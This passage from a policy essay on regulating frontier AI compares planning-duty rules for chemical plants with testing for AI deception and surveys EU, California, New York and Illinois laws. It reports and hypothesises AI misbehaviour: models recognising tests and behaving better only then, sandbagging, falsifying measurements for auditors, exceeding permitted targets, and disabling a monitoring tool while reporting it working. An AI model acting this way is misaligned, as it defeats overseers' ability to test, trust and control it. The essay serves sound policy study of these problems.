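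National data on less severe accidents are more plentiful. EPA counted 147 accidents at 12,396 registered facilities in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 facilities in 2023. The rate fell by about 41 per cent, from 11.9 to 7.0 accidents per 1,000 facilities. This is encouraging, but the programme had been in place long before 2014, and the figures include no comparison group of similar plants outside it, so better equipment or changes in the mix of plants could account for some of the improvement. Minor and major accidents also count equally, so the rate could fall while the risk of a catastrophe stayed the same.

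New Jersey allows a rough comparison because it had its own requirement for plants to consider safer technologies. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates in places with such requirements were no lower than the national rate, and concluded that a national requirement would probably not reduce accidents. Three years later it decided that New Jersey's figures could not support a meaningful conclusion, because the relevant industries there had only zero to two accidents a year. The later view is more convincing, since with so few accidents even a very effective requirement might make no visible difference.

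The National Academies committee suggested that regulators and industry collect data on near misses and other events that may precede a disaster. These events are more common than disasters, and tracking them could help regulators see whether a rule is working and help firms assess their own programmes. But the committee cautioned that such events may not be closely enough related to major accidents to serve as an enforceable standard. Near-miss counts also depend on people reporting them, so a plant that starts taking near misses seriously may appear to become more dangerous. If a regulator punished high counts, plants would have a reason to report fewer near misses.

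### The dispute over EPA's 2024 amendments

The difficulty of measuring results has become part of a political dispute. EPA tightened the Risk Management Program in 2017, reversed most of the new prevention requirements in 2019, tightened the program again in 2024, and proposed another reversal in 2026. Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, testified against the latest proposal. She called the process a "never-ending game of ping pong" in her article about the testimony, *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* (Minovi, 2026).

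The 2024 amendments included several duties for facilities that had already had an accident. EPA's summary, *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*, lists third-party compliance audits and investigations of an accident's root causes. Facilities in oil refining and chemical manufacturing would also have to analyse safer technologies, and the facilities that EPA considered riskier would have to adopt at least one practicable safeguard. EPA gave facilities until 10 May 2027 to comply with most of the new requirements.

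Industry groups asked EPA to reconsider the amendments in May 2024, and the agency refused that December. After the change of administration, EPA announced on 12 March 2025 that it would reconsider them, and in February 2026 it published a proposal to remove or weaken many of them. Existing facilities would no longer have to analyse safer technologies, but the requirement would apply to new processes in the strictest tier. EPA proposed either abolishing the third-party audit requirement immediately or keeping a modified version for ten years, with audits required after two accidents in five years instead of after one.

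EPA estimates that the proposal would save firms about $235 million to $240 million a year, mostly by no longer requiring plants to adopt safer technologies. Dropping third-party audits would save only about $2 million to $7.5 million a year, depending on the option, so cost alone is a fairly weak reason for dropping them.

EPA's main argument is that accidents were already falling and that it has no specific data showing that the 2024 requirements would reduce them further. The agency thinks the decline suggests that many plants had effective programmes. It would rather take enforcement action against individual badly run facilities than impose new costs on whole sectors.

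This argument has some merit, since the costs are much easier to establish than the benefits. But EPA has had little opportunity to collect the data whose absence it cites as a reason for repeal, because plants do not have to comply with the audit requirement until 2027 and most of the 2017 amendments, which also included third-party audits, never took effect. The overall fall in accidents also doesn't show whether plants that have just had an accident would benefit from an outside audit. A legislature that wants a planning duty to survive this kind of challenge should decide at the outset what evidence the regulator should collect, and how much of it would justify keeping or repealing the duty.

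The comment period on EPA's proposal has closed. In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane reported in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* that a final rule was expected later that year, which would be before most of the 2024 requirements are due to take effect.

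## Whether testing for deception meets the conditions for this kind of rule

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer argue that a planning duty is most justified when the government would find the outcome expensive to measure, and when firms differ so much, or change their technology so often, that officials cannot sensibly prescribe a method. Firms must also understand better than the regulator how their conduct affects the risk, and the regulator must be able to tell whether they are managing it well.

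Pass marks and prescriptive rules will work badly if outcomes are hard to measure and methods vary. A planning duty may also work badly in those conditions, since firms and inspectors may both lack the knowledge it relies on. Deception easily meets the condition that outcomes be hard to measure, and the doubts are mostly about whether firms and inspectors have that knowledge.

### What a clean result proves

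Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no deception. If the model deceives in a share p of tests, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no deception is (1 − p) to the power of 3,000. For a p of 0.1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. It is even smaller for higher rates, so statisticians would put the rate below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. As a shortcut, they get this limit by dividing three by the number of clean tests.

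Even a limit of 0.1 per cent allows a lot of deception in a popular model. The table assumes that people use the model 10 million times a day.

| Clean test runs | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Deceptive cases a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below these limits, or zero. But to rule out more than one case a day, a developer would need 30 million runs without deception and would have to check every one.

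The calculation also assumes that testers notice deception whenever it occurs. If they notice only half of it, the limit after 3,000 clean runs doubles to 0.2 per cent. Test runs are also not always independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model behaves much the same way each time it meets the same scenario. The testers then have evidence from only 30 situations, so the limit is closer to 10 per cent.

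The choice of scenarios can matter more than their number. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes 2025 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In these tests, GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements or broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, though less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. How often it deceived depended significantly on the goals testers wrote into its instructions. A regulator who wanted to set a maximum rate of deception would therefore have to fix the instructions too, and the measured rate would be weak evidence of how models behave under other instructions.

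OpenAI has published a clean result of this kind for a related form of misbehaviour. It built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in none.

A fall from 48 per cent to zero on the same test is good evidence that the newer model behaves differently on that test. How low the true rate is remains uncertain and depends on the number of runs; even after 100 clean runs, it could be as high as about 3 per cent. The result also doesn't show whether Astra respects its limits generally or only in situations like the test. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, OpenAI stated that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability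 across settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines the arithmetic because the model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests and always behaves honestly when it does. Only about 300 of the 3,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper limit on its rate of deception rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, or 100,000 cases a day. If the model recognises every test, the clean result sets no limit.

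Juice testing has no equivalent problem, because bacteria grow in a laboratory dish whether or not anyone is looking for them.

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models reasoned about what a grader wanted and searched for the files that would score them. He gave rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Because the models differ, the gap does not show how much the training contributed.

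The rates also vary with the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo had earlier found Sonnet 3.7 reasoning about being tested in up to a third of runs on some scenarios. It also cites Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases at one stage of training and 80 per cent at a later one. OpenAI saw o3 and newer models reason more about grading and oversight during some training that aimed only to make them more capable. Developers may therefore increase evaluation awareness without trying to.

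Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's awareness directly. It suggests that some of the good behaviour seen in tests depends on the model believing it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, likewise write that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

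A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was reading a test question or a message from a real user. At the best point in each model, the classifier did clearly better than chance. Yet when the models answered each of 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times, at least 93.9 per cent of every model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

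The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention testing. Test questions and real messages also differ in style, so the classifier may have partly detected style. But when the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, several models mentioned being tested more frequently than before, which suggests that the signal is at least somewhat related to testing.

This makes it hard to interpret a fall in how often models say they are being tested. The trade publication Forkast reported that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol said it was being tested in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model might recognise fewer tests, or it might mention it less often when it does recognise one. In June 2026 Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized".

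Li and colleagues asked models directly to identify tests, rather than relying on what models mention unprompted. They gave 12 models 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. Model size may explain some of that rise, since Anthropic's lowest-scoring model is small and its highest-scoring model is large.

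These scores measure what models can recognise when asked. A model may not raise the question by itself, so the researchers treat the scores as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. But this assumes that the models answer honestly, which neither these researchers nor earlier ones have tested. A model could hide its awareness by giving wrong answers, so deception could distort a measure meant to show whether deception tests are trustworthy.

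Deception therefore meets the condition that outcomes be hard to measure, but in one respect its outcomes are too hard to measure. Coglianese and Lazer assume that the government has at least a general understanding of the outcome it wants, even if it can't monitor that outcome well. In food and chemicals, the government also learns about some failures eventually, because people fall ill and tanks explode. Successful deception may produce no such signal, so a regulator could go years without learning that developers' plans were failing.

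### Few developers, changing methods

AI seems well suited to flexible rules because its uses are so varied. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Coglianese lists detecting cancer, flagging fraudulent card payments and targeting political advertising, among others. He concludes that no regulator could tell all the firms involved how to design their systems. He also asks "Exactly how safe is safe enough?" and doubts that regulators could write performance standards clear enough to monitor.

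This argument is weaker for developers of frontier models. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, OSHA's process safety rule covered more than 25,000 facilities, from refineries to water treatment plants. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and they build similar products in similar ways. Li and colleagues were able to give the same records to models from several of them. If variety among firms were the only consideration, a regulator could probably write one set of tests for all of them.

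But Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as uniform only if its technology also tends to be stable over time, and frontier AI clearly does not meet that condition. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether models exceed their permitted targets, and published results in September. If a regulator had fixed a list of required tests in June, the list would not have included this one.

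Methods also transfer poorly between models. Earlier researchers chose five questions that detected evaluation awareness well in GPT-4.1 and used them on every model. When Li and colleagues instead chose questions separately for each model, they detected more awareness in three of the four models they compared, by up to 0.08 on their scale. On the fourth, GPT-5.4, the old questions did about as well. They argue that nobody can know in advance which models a fixed set of questions will suit.

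The case for flexibility therefore rests mainly on how fast the methods change. The small number of developers helps in a different way, because the regulator could read each testing plan closely. Coglianese and Lazer note that approving plans in advance becomes prohibitively expensive when an agency has many sites and few staff, but this would be less of an obstacle here.

### What developers don't know either

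Coglianese and Lazer assume "for sake of analysis" that firms can generally work out how to achieve a public goal more easily than the government can. This is plausible in food safety because firms can draw on settled science. The managers of an apple juice plant know its pipes, suppliers and staff better than any inspector does. They can combine that knowledge with microbiology that others have already worked out, such as which bacteria matter and what temperature kills them. The FDA even gives them a suitable critical limit.

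AI developers are far better informed about their own models than a regulator is, in that they can examine a model's internal activity, read its reasoning and see how customers use it. Outside researchers usually can't do this for commercial models. Li and colleagues, for example, had to assemble their examples of ordinary use from public sources, and they acknowledge that these probably don't match any company's real traffic.

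Deception testing has no established science comparable to microbiology in food safety. Nobody has established which forms of deception a given model is capable of, or which tests would reliably reveal them. The developer has better access to the model than the regulator does, but may be just as unsure what to look for. This lack of knowledge is the most important difference between deception and the hazards that governments have so far regulated through planning duties.

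BP's hazard teams at its Texas City refinery missed the danger of an overfilled tower, but engineers already knew enough to foresee it, so a more careful team could have found the problem. A team testing an AI for deception could be careful, honest and well staffed, follow its plan completely, and still miss the deception because no method for finding it existed.

One reply is that a duty to search can produce the missing knowledge. Coglianese and Lazer point out that firms often fail to look for improvements because the expected gain does not cover the cost of looking. A planning duty requires them to look anyway, and they may then discover things they would not otherwise have studied. Coglianese and Crum apply this to AI. They accept that its harms may be ill-defined or hidden, but argue that management-based rules are especially valuable in such cases because they can make firms define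 the harms more clearly and scan for a broad range of them.

This reply is convincing where ignorance comes from too little research, and recent findings suggest that some of it does. Li and colleagues found avoidable errors in the usual ways of measuring evaluation awareness. Besides the problem with fixed questions, they found that a model's apparent awareness depended partly on which other model had produced the examples of ordinary use. Every judging model, for instance, rated records from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as more like ordinary use. This could change which models ranked as most aware. A testing duty could lead to much more research of this kind.

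Li and colleagues published their methods, but a developer might keep what it learned to itself. In the juice industry, every plant could use the same studies of heat treatment. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that firms may leave a hazard out of their plans if inspectors are unlikely to spot it, particularly when it would be expensive to fix. A duty to search for deception would probably produce more useful knowledge if developers also had to share their methods with one another or with the regulator.

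A developer that runs a thousand tests and finds no deception still can't tell whether the model is honest or the tests are poor. To check the tests, it has to try them on a model known to deceive, as in a planted-flaw exercise. Even then, it learns only how well they detect the kind of deception that somebody thought to plant.

### Whether officials could recognise good testing

In the Regulatory Review article, Coglianese says that a management-based rule does not require regulators to know as much as the firms, but that they must build the capacity to assess how well firms manage their risks. This is feasible in a juice plant, because an inspector can judge whether a heating step is adequate with less knowledge than it takes to run the plant. It is harder with deception, because judging whether a plan for adversarial testing is any good requires knowing nearly as much about testing as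 the people who wrote it.

Some government staff have this knowledge. Two of the researchers behind *EvalDetectBench* work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Officials with their experience could spot a developer that measured evaluation awareness with questions chosen for a different model, or that did not measure it at all, but they could not easily say what would have been enough. The Institute also lacks the powers of a regulator, so a government would still have to combine this expertise with the power to enforce rules.

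Specialists can sometimes tell whether their tests are working even when they can't reach a conclusion about the model. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested that the results were unreliable. This was a sensible decision, and a regulator would find it useful to know about. A planning rule could require developers to check whether their tests have stopped working and to report it if they have.

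How well inspectors can enforce the rule depends partly on how precisely it describes good testing. Coglianese and Lazer warn that vague requirements are hard to enforce consistently and make it easier for inspectors to side with the firms they oversee. Very detailed requirements avoid these problems but remove the flexibility that justified a planning rule. In testing for deception, the regulator would also have to revise the details often, because a description of good testing could be out of date within a year.

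Testing for deception meets the conditions that count against pass marks and fixed methods, but only partly meets those that would make a planning duty effective. Developers have better access to their models than anyone else, but they have no established science to apply. A regulator could recognise clearly inadequate testing but would struggle to certify that testing was adequate. Requiring developers to look for deception is still justified, but compliance should not be treated as proof that a model is safe.

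### Coglianese and Crum's case and its limits

Coglianese and Crum are more optimistic about AI in general. They argue that fixed rules, which they compare to guardrails on a road, suit a technology only if the regulator knows how it will develop. Management-based rules are more like leashes, which leave room to move but keep a person in charge.

They illustrate this with a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian on a dark road in Arizona in 2018. They suggest that a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. A planning duty works best in cases like this, because a reviewer with no special knowledge of the software could have thought of testing in the dark. It is harder to name an equally obvious gap in a testing plan that would help a reviewer find a deceptive model.

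The harms Coglianese and Crum discuss in detail are collisions, suicides linked to social media, and biased classification. People can generally observe these afterwards, even if they argue about the cause. Coglianese and Crum also briefly consider an AI tool that defies the goals of both the firm and the regulator, which they compare to a dog that refuses to obey. For tools with a bad record, they suggest more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or government approval of the firm's plan. These measures would help with a model that misbehaves openly, but less with one that behaves well whenever it detects monitoring.

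Their evidence that such rules reduce risk comes from toxic air pollution and food safety, where researchers could measure emissions and illnesses. They don't claim this evidence settles the question for AI. They say that good results are never guaranteed, and that without continuing oversight firms may produce the required analyses only as a formality. Their claim that management-based regulation is often "the only practical option" for ill-defined harms compares it with other rules, so it depends on how bad those alternatives are.

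### How the alternatives compare

Some people would rather have the government decide which models developers may release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI models above some threshold of capability. Licensing puts the burden on the developer, who must satisfy the agency before releasing a model. Capability is also easier to test than honesty, because completing a task shows that a model can do it.

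Failing a capability test is weaker evidence than passing one, since the model may have underperformed on purpose. A licensing agency that asked for proof that a model does not deceive would face the same measurement problem as a regulator setting a pass mark. If it asked instead for evidence of a thorough search for deception, it would be enforcing a planning duty in advance. Capability thresholds are more useful for deciding which developers the duty should cover. This fits Coglianese and Crum's view that requirements should be strictest where a system could do the most harm.

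Prescribed tests produce comparable results. Li and colleagues want developers to routinely measure evaluation awareness and report it with their safety test results. A regulator could require that fairly easily, and readers would learn how far to trust each result. But the researchers' own findings are a reason not to fix the exact questions in a rule. Developers could also prepare their models for any tests they knew about in advance. A short list of required tests could still be a useful minimum if developers had to add their own.

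Liability requires much less knowledge from the regulator. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should pay for harm even when they were not careless. He also proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes too large for any company to compensate. A developer facing such claims would have reason to use whatever tests worked best, including ones that no regulator had thought of. But since nobody sues over deception that goes unnoticed, a developer could save money by not looking for it. A duty to test would support liability because the test records could show what the developer knew.

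*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) proposes starting with broad principles for safe development, while regulators closely supervise how companies apply them and quickly build their own expertise. As good practice becomes clearer, regulators would write more of it into specific rules. The proposal assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are still young and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions fit deception testing fairly well, although developers' better access to their models does not guarantee that they will find better methods.

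Their approach also shares the main weakness of a planning duty, because a principle such as "test adequately for deception" gives a regulator little to enforce in the early years, when it has the least expertise. A planning rule is somewhat better because it can require a written analysis, a testing plan and records from the start. A requirement to measure and report evaluation awareness could become a specific rule quite soon, if the regulator could update the method. A maximum rate of deception would have to wait until researchers could show that a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.

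## What current AI laws require of adversarial testing

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the dangers of the most advanced AI models. All four leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, and none sets a pass mark for deception. Only the EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing. The state laws require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it, so how much testing they must do depends largely on what they committed to in the plan.

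The table's EU column assumes that the developer follows the EU's voluntary code of practice. The state laws define a "large frontier developer" as one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plan and audit from 2028 |
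| Who must assess risks | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Does it name adversarial testing? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who sees the results | The EU's AI Office, in a report before release | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary; an outside auditor |
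| Must officials approve the plan? | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. These are large-scale risks that come with the most capable models, such as serious harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

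A developer therefore has to test for deception only where it could contribute to harm on that scale. The duty probably doesn't cover a coding assistant that occasionally claims to have run a program when it hasn't. It is more likely to cover a model that hides its actions from the people monitoring it, because they might not stop it in time.

The reference to the state of the art, like PSM's reference to good engineering practices, directs firms to methods developed by others, though few of these are settled for deception. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that meets a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply on the points the standard covers. Standards bodies could therefore one day introduce a pass mark for deception without any change to the Act, although developers could still try to comply another way.

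*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. The experts who led its drafting describe it as voluntary in their *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*. A developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

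According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer following the Code's safety chapter identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it has to reduce them and reassess them until they are. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Deception matters most for loss of control, because people can't reliably control a model that misleads them about what it is doing.

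The developer also writes the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. According to the law firm BCLP, these criteria are part of a framework that the developer must reassess at least every 12 months. They resemble the critical limits in a food safety plan, except that a developer has no study linking a given rate of deception in tests to the risk of losing control of the model.

The Code's evaluation requirements address deception more directly. Signatories must use up-to-date techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). They must normally also use independent outside evaluators, although the Code allows exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. These requirements set a minimum level of effort, so a developer could meet them and still get a misleading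 result, but it could not ignore the possibility of sandbagging.

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must send a report on its risk analysis to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It does not need the Office's approval to go ahead. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

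### California's duty to write a plan and follow it

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

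The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it reviews the results before release. The developer must also describe how it manages risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Deception is an obvious way for a model to do that, so it would be hard to write an honest framework that left deception out.

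SB 53 does not mention red-teaming and has no criteria for judging whether a developer's assessment is good enough. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not clearly require it to use any.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. If a company had promised 1,000 adversarial runs before each release and carried out 200, the state's Attorney General could sue. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate testing," so the law gives developers some reason to make vague promises. They can also weaken a promise later, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Unlike Braithwaite's scheme, SB 53 does not require an agency to approve the framework first.

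The disclosure duties are more specific. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the full version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

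SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Suppose a company's tests repeatedly showed its model disabling a monitoring tool, and the company announced that it had found no sign of such behaviour. The Attorney General could show that the announcement was misleading without a pass mark, but would need to know about the tests. SB 53 does not require anyone to inspect the tests routinely, so an employee might have to report them. The law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers.

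### When a deceptive model counts as an incident

SB 53 refers to deception explicitly only in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, contain the same definition. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases of stolen model weights or loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if all of these conditions hold:

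- The model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
- The way it happens shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A model that deceives only its users does not meet the first condition. The second condition excludes most of what a red team would find, because red teams design their tests to bring out bad behaviour.

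This exclusion makes sense. If developers had to report every deceptive answer in a test to the state, those that tested most thoroughly would have the worst records, as with near-miss reports in chemical plants, and some might test less. But with the exclusion, officials may learn of deception only after it has occurred in real use, and only if somebody notices it.

Underperformance in the memo test would be exempt because the testers planted the memo to provoke it. The rule is less clear if a model secretly underperforms in a routine test of its hacking ability, since that test is designed to measure hacking rather than to elicit deception. On a literal reading, the developer might have to report the underperformance if it subverted the developer's monitoring and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has an obvious interest in finding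 that the risk was not materially greater.

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In all three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

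### What New York removed from its law

The first version of New York's bill had stricter testing requirements. According to National Law Review, it required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. Developers also had to put safeguards in place to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

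New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amending law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments removed the duties to keep replicable test records and to prevent unreasonable risk. They also reduced the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

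For deception testing, the loss of the record-keeping duty matters more than the loss of the duty to prevent unreasonable risk. The records would have let an outside expert rerun a developer's tests and try small variations, for example to see whether a result showing no deception depended on the model recognising the test. The duty to prevent unreasonable risk would have been harder to apply, because a court would have had to decide how much deception was reasonable.

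The final Act is still slightly stricter than California's. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. New York is also setting up an office, funded by the developers, within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can make rules to implement the Act and may consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. It could probably use these powers to learn much more about how developers test for deception. It is less clear whether the office could order them to run particular tests, because the Act mentions additional reporting and publication but not additional testing.

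### Independent audits in Illinois and California

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). In most other respects it follows the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) treats the three as a common model for state regulation.

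From 2028 a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on site and may limit note-taking.

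The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. State officials are also entitled to the redacted copy, so the auditor may know more about the developer's tests than the regulator does.

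The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law. If a framework promises tests for deception, the auditor can check whether staff ran them and acted on the findings as promised. The auditor doesn't have to judge the quality of the tests or run its own. An Illinois auditor could therefore repeat the mistake of BP's auditors without breaking the law, though the duty to assess internal controls allows a conscientious auditor to do more.

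Two California laws of 9 September 2026 take a different approach to audits. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and designated organizations must report on their methods every year. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

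SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, but it gives them a reason to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, a court may treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. The annual reports could also help regulators elsewhere, since they would make public how several groups of specialists think AI risks should be assessed.

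### One test result under all four laws

Suppose that in 2028 a developer covered by all four laws tests a new model before release. In 40 of 1,000 adversarial runs, the model switches off a monitoring tool and reports that the tool is still working.

In the EU, a developer that follows the Code and finds that its model deceives in 4 per cent of test runs has to compare that rate with its own criteria for loss of control. If it had decided to tolerate deception in no more than 1 per cent of runs, the model would fail, and the developer would have to fix the problem and assess the risk again. But if its criteria concerned only the model's capabilities, the 4 per cent rate might not count against release. The AI Office should see the analysis in either case and could ask why the criteria were so lenient.

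In the three states, the result is not a reportable incident, because the test was designed to elicit the behaviour. If the test formed part of an assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer must publish a summary of the result. The summary may not have to include the 4 per cent figure, since the laws don't say how precise it must be. The developer must also do whatever its framework prescribes for such a finding. In Illinois, an auditor could check whether it did, possibly months after the release.

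Now suppose the developer releases the model, and an engineer finds it doing the same thing during ordinary work inside the company. The exemption for evaluations no longer applies. If the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to Illinois and New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days.

None of the state laws would have blocked the release over the 4 per cent result alone. A developer would have to hold back a model with that result, or revise its framework, only if the framework ruled out releasing it.

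### The White House accord and federal opposition to state laws

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. These resemble parts of Illinois's law, under which a company could be fined from 2028 for failing to appoint an auditor. The accord has no such penalty, but it may still influence companies that care about their reputation or their relations with the government.

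The federal government has also opposed state regulation. By April 2026 the president had issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". His policy framework called for federal law to override state laws, including those on AI development. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. A successful challenge could remove the duty to follow a published framework in those states, and the accord would not create a court-enforceable duty to replace it.

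### Which duties are management-based

Article 55 and the Code together form the fullest management-based rule of the four. A developer must analyse its model's risks, test for them, act on unacceptable results and document what it did. The Code also sets minimum quality standards for evaluations, including precautions against deception by the model. The Code is voluntary, so only Article 55 is binding, and it is much less detailed.

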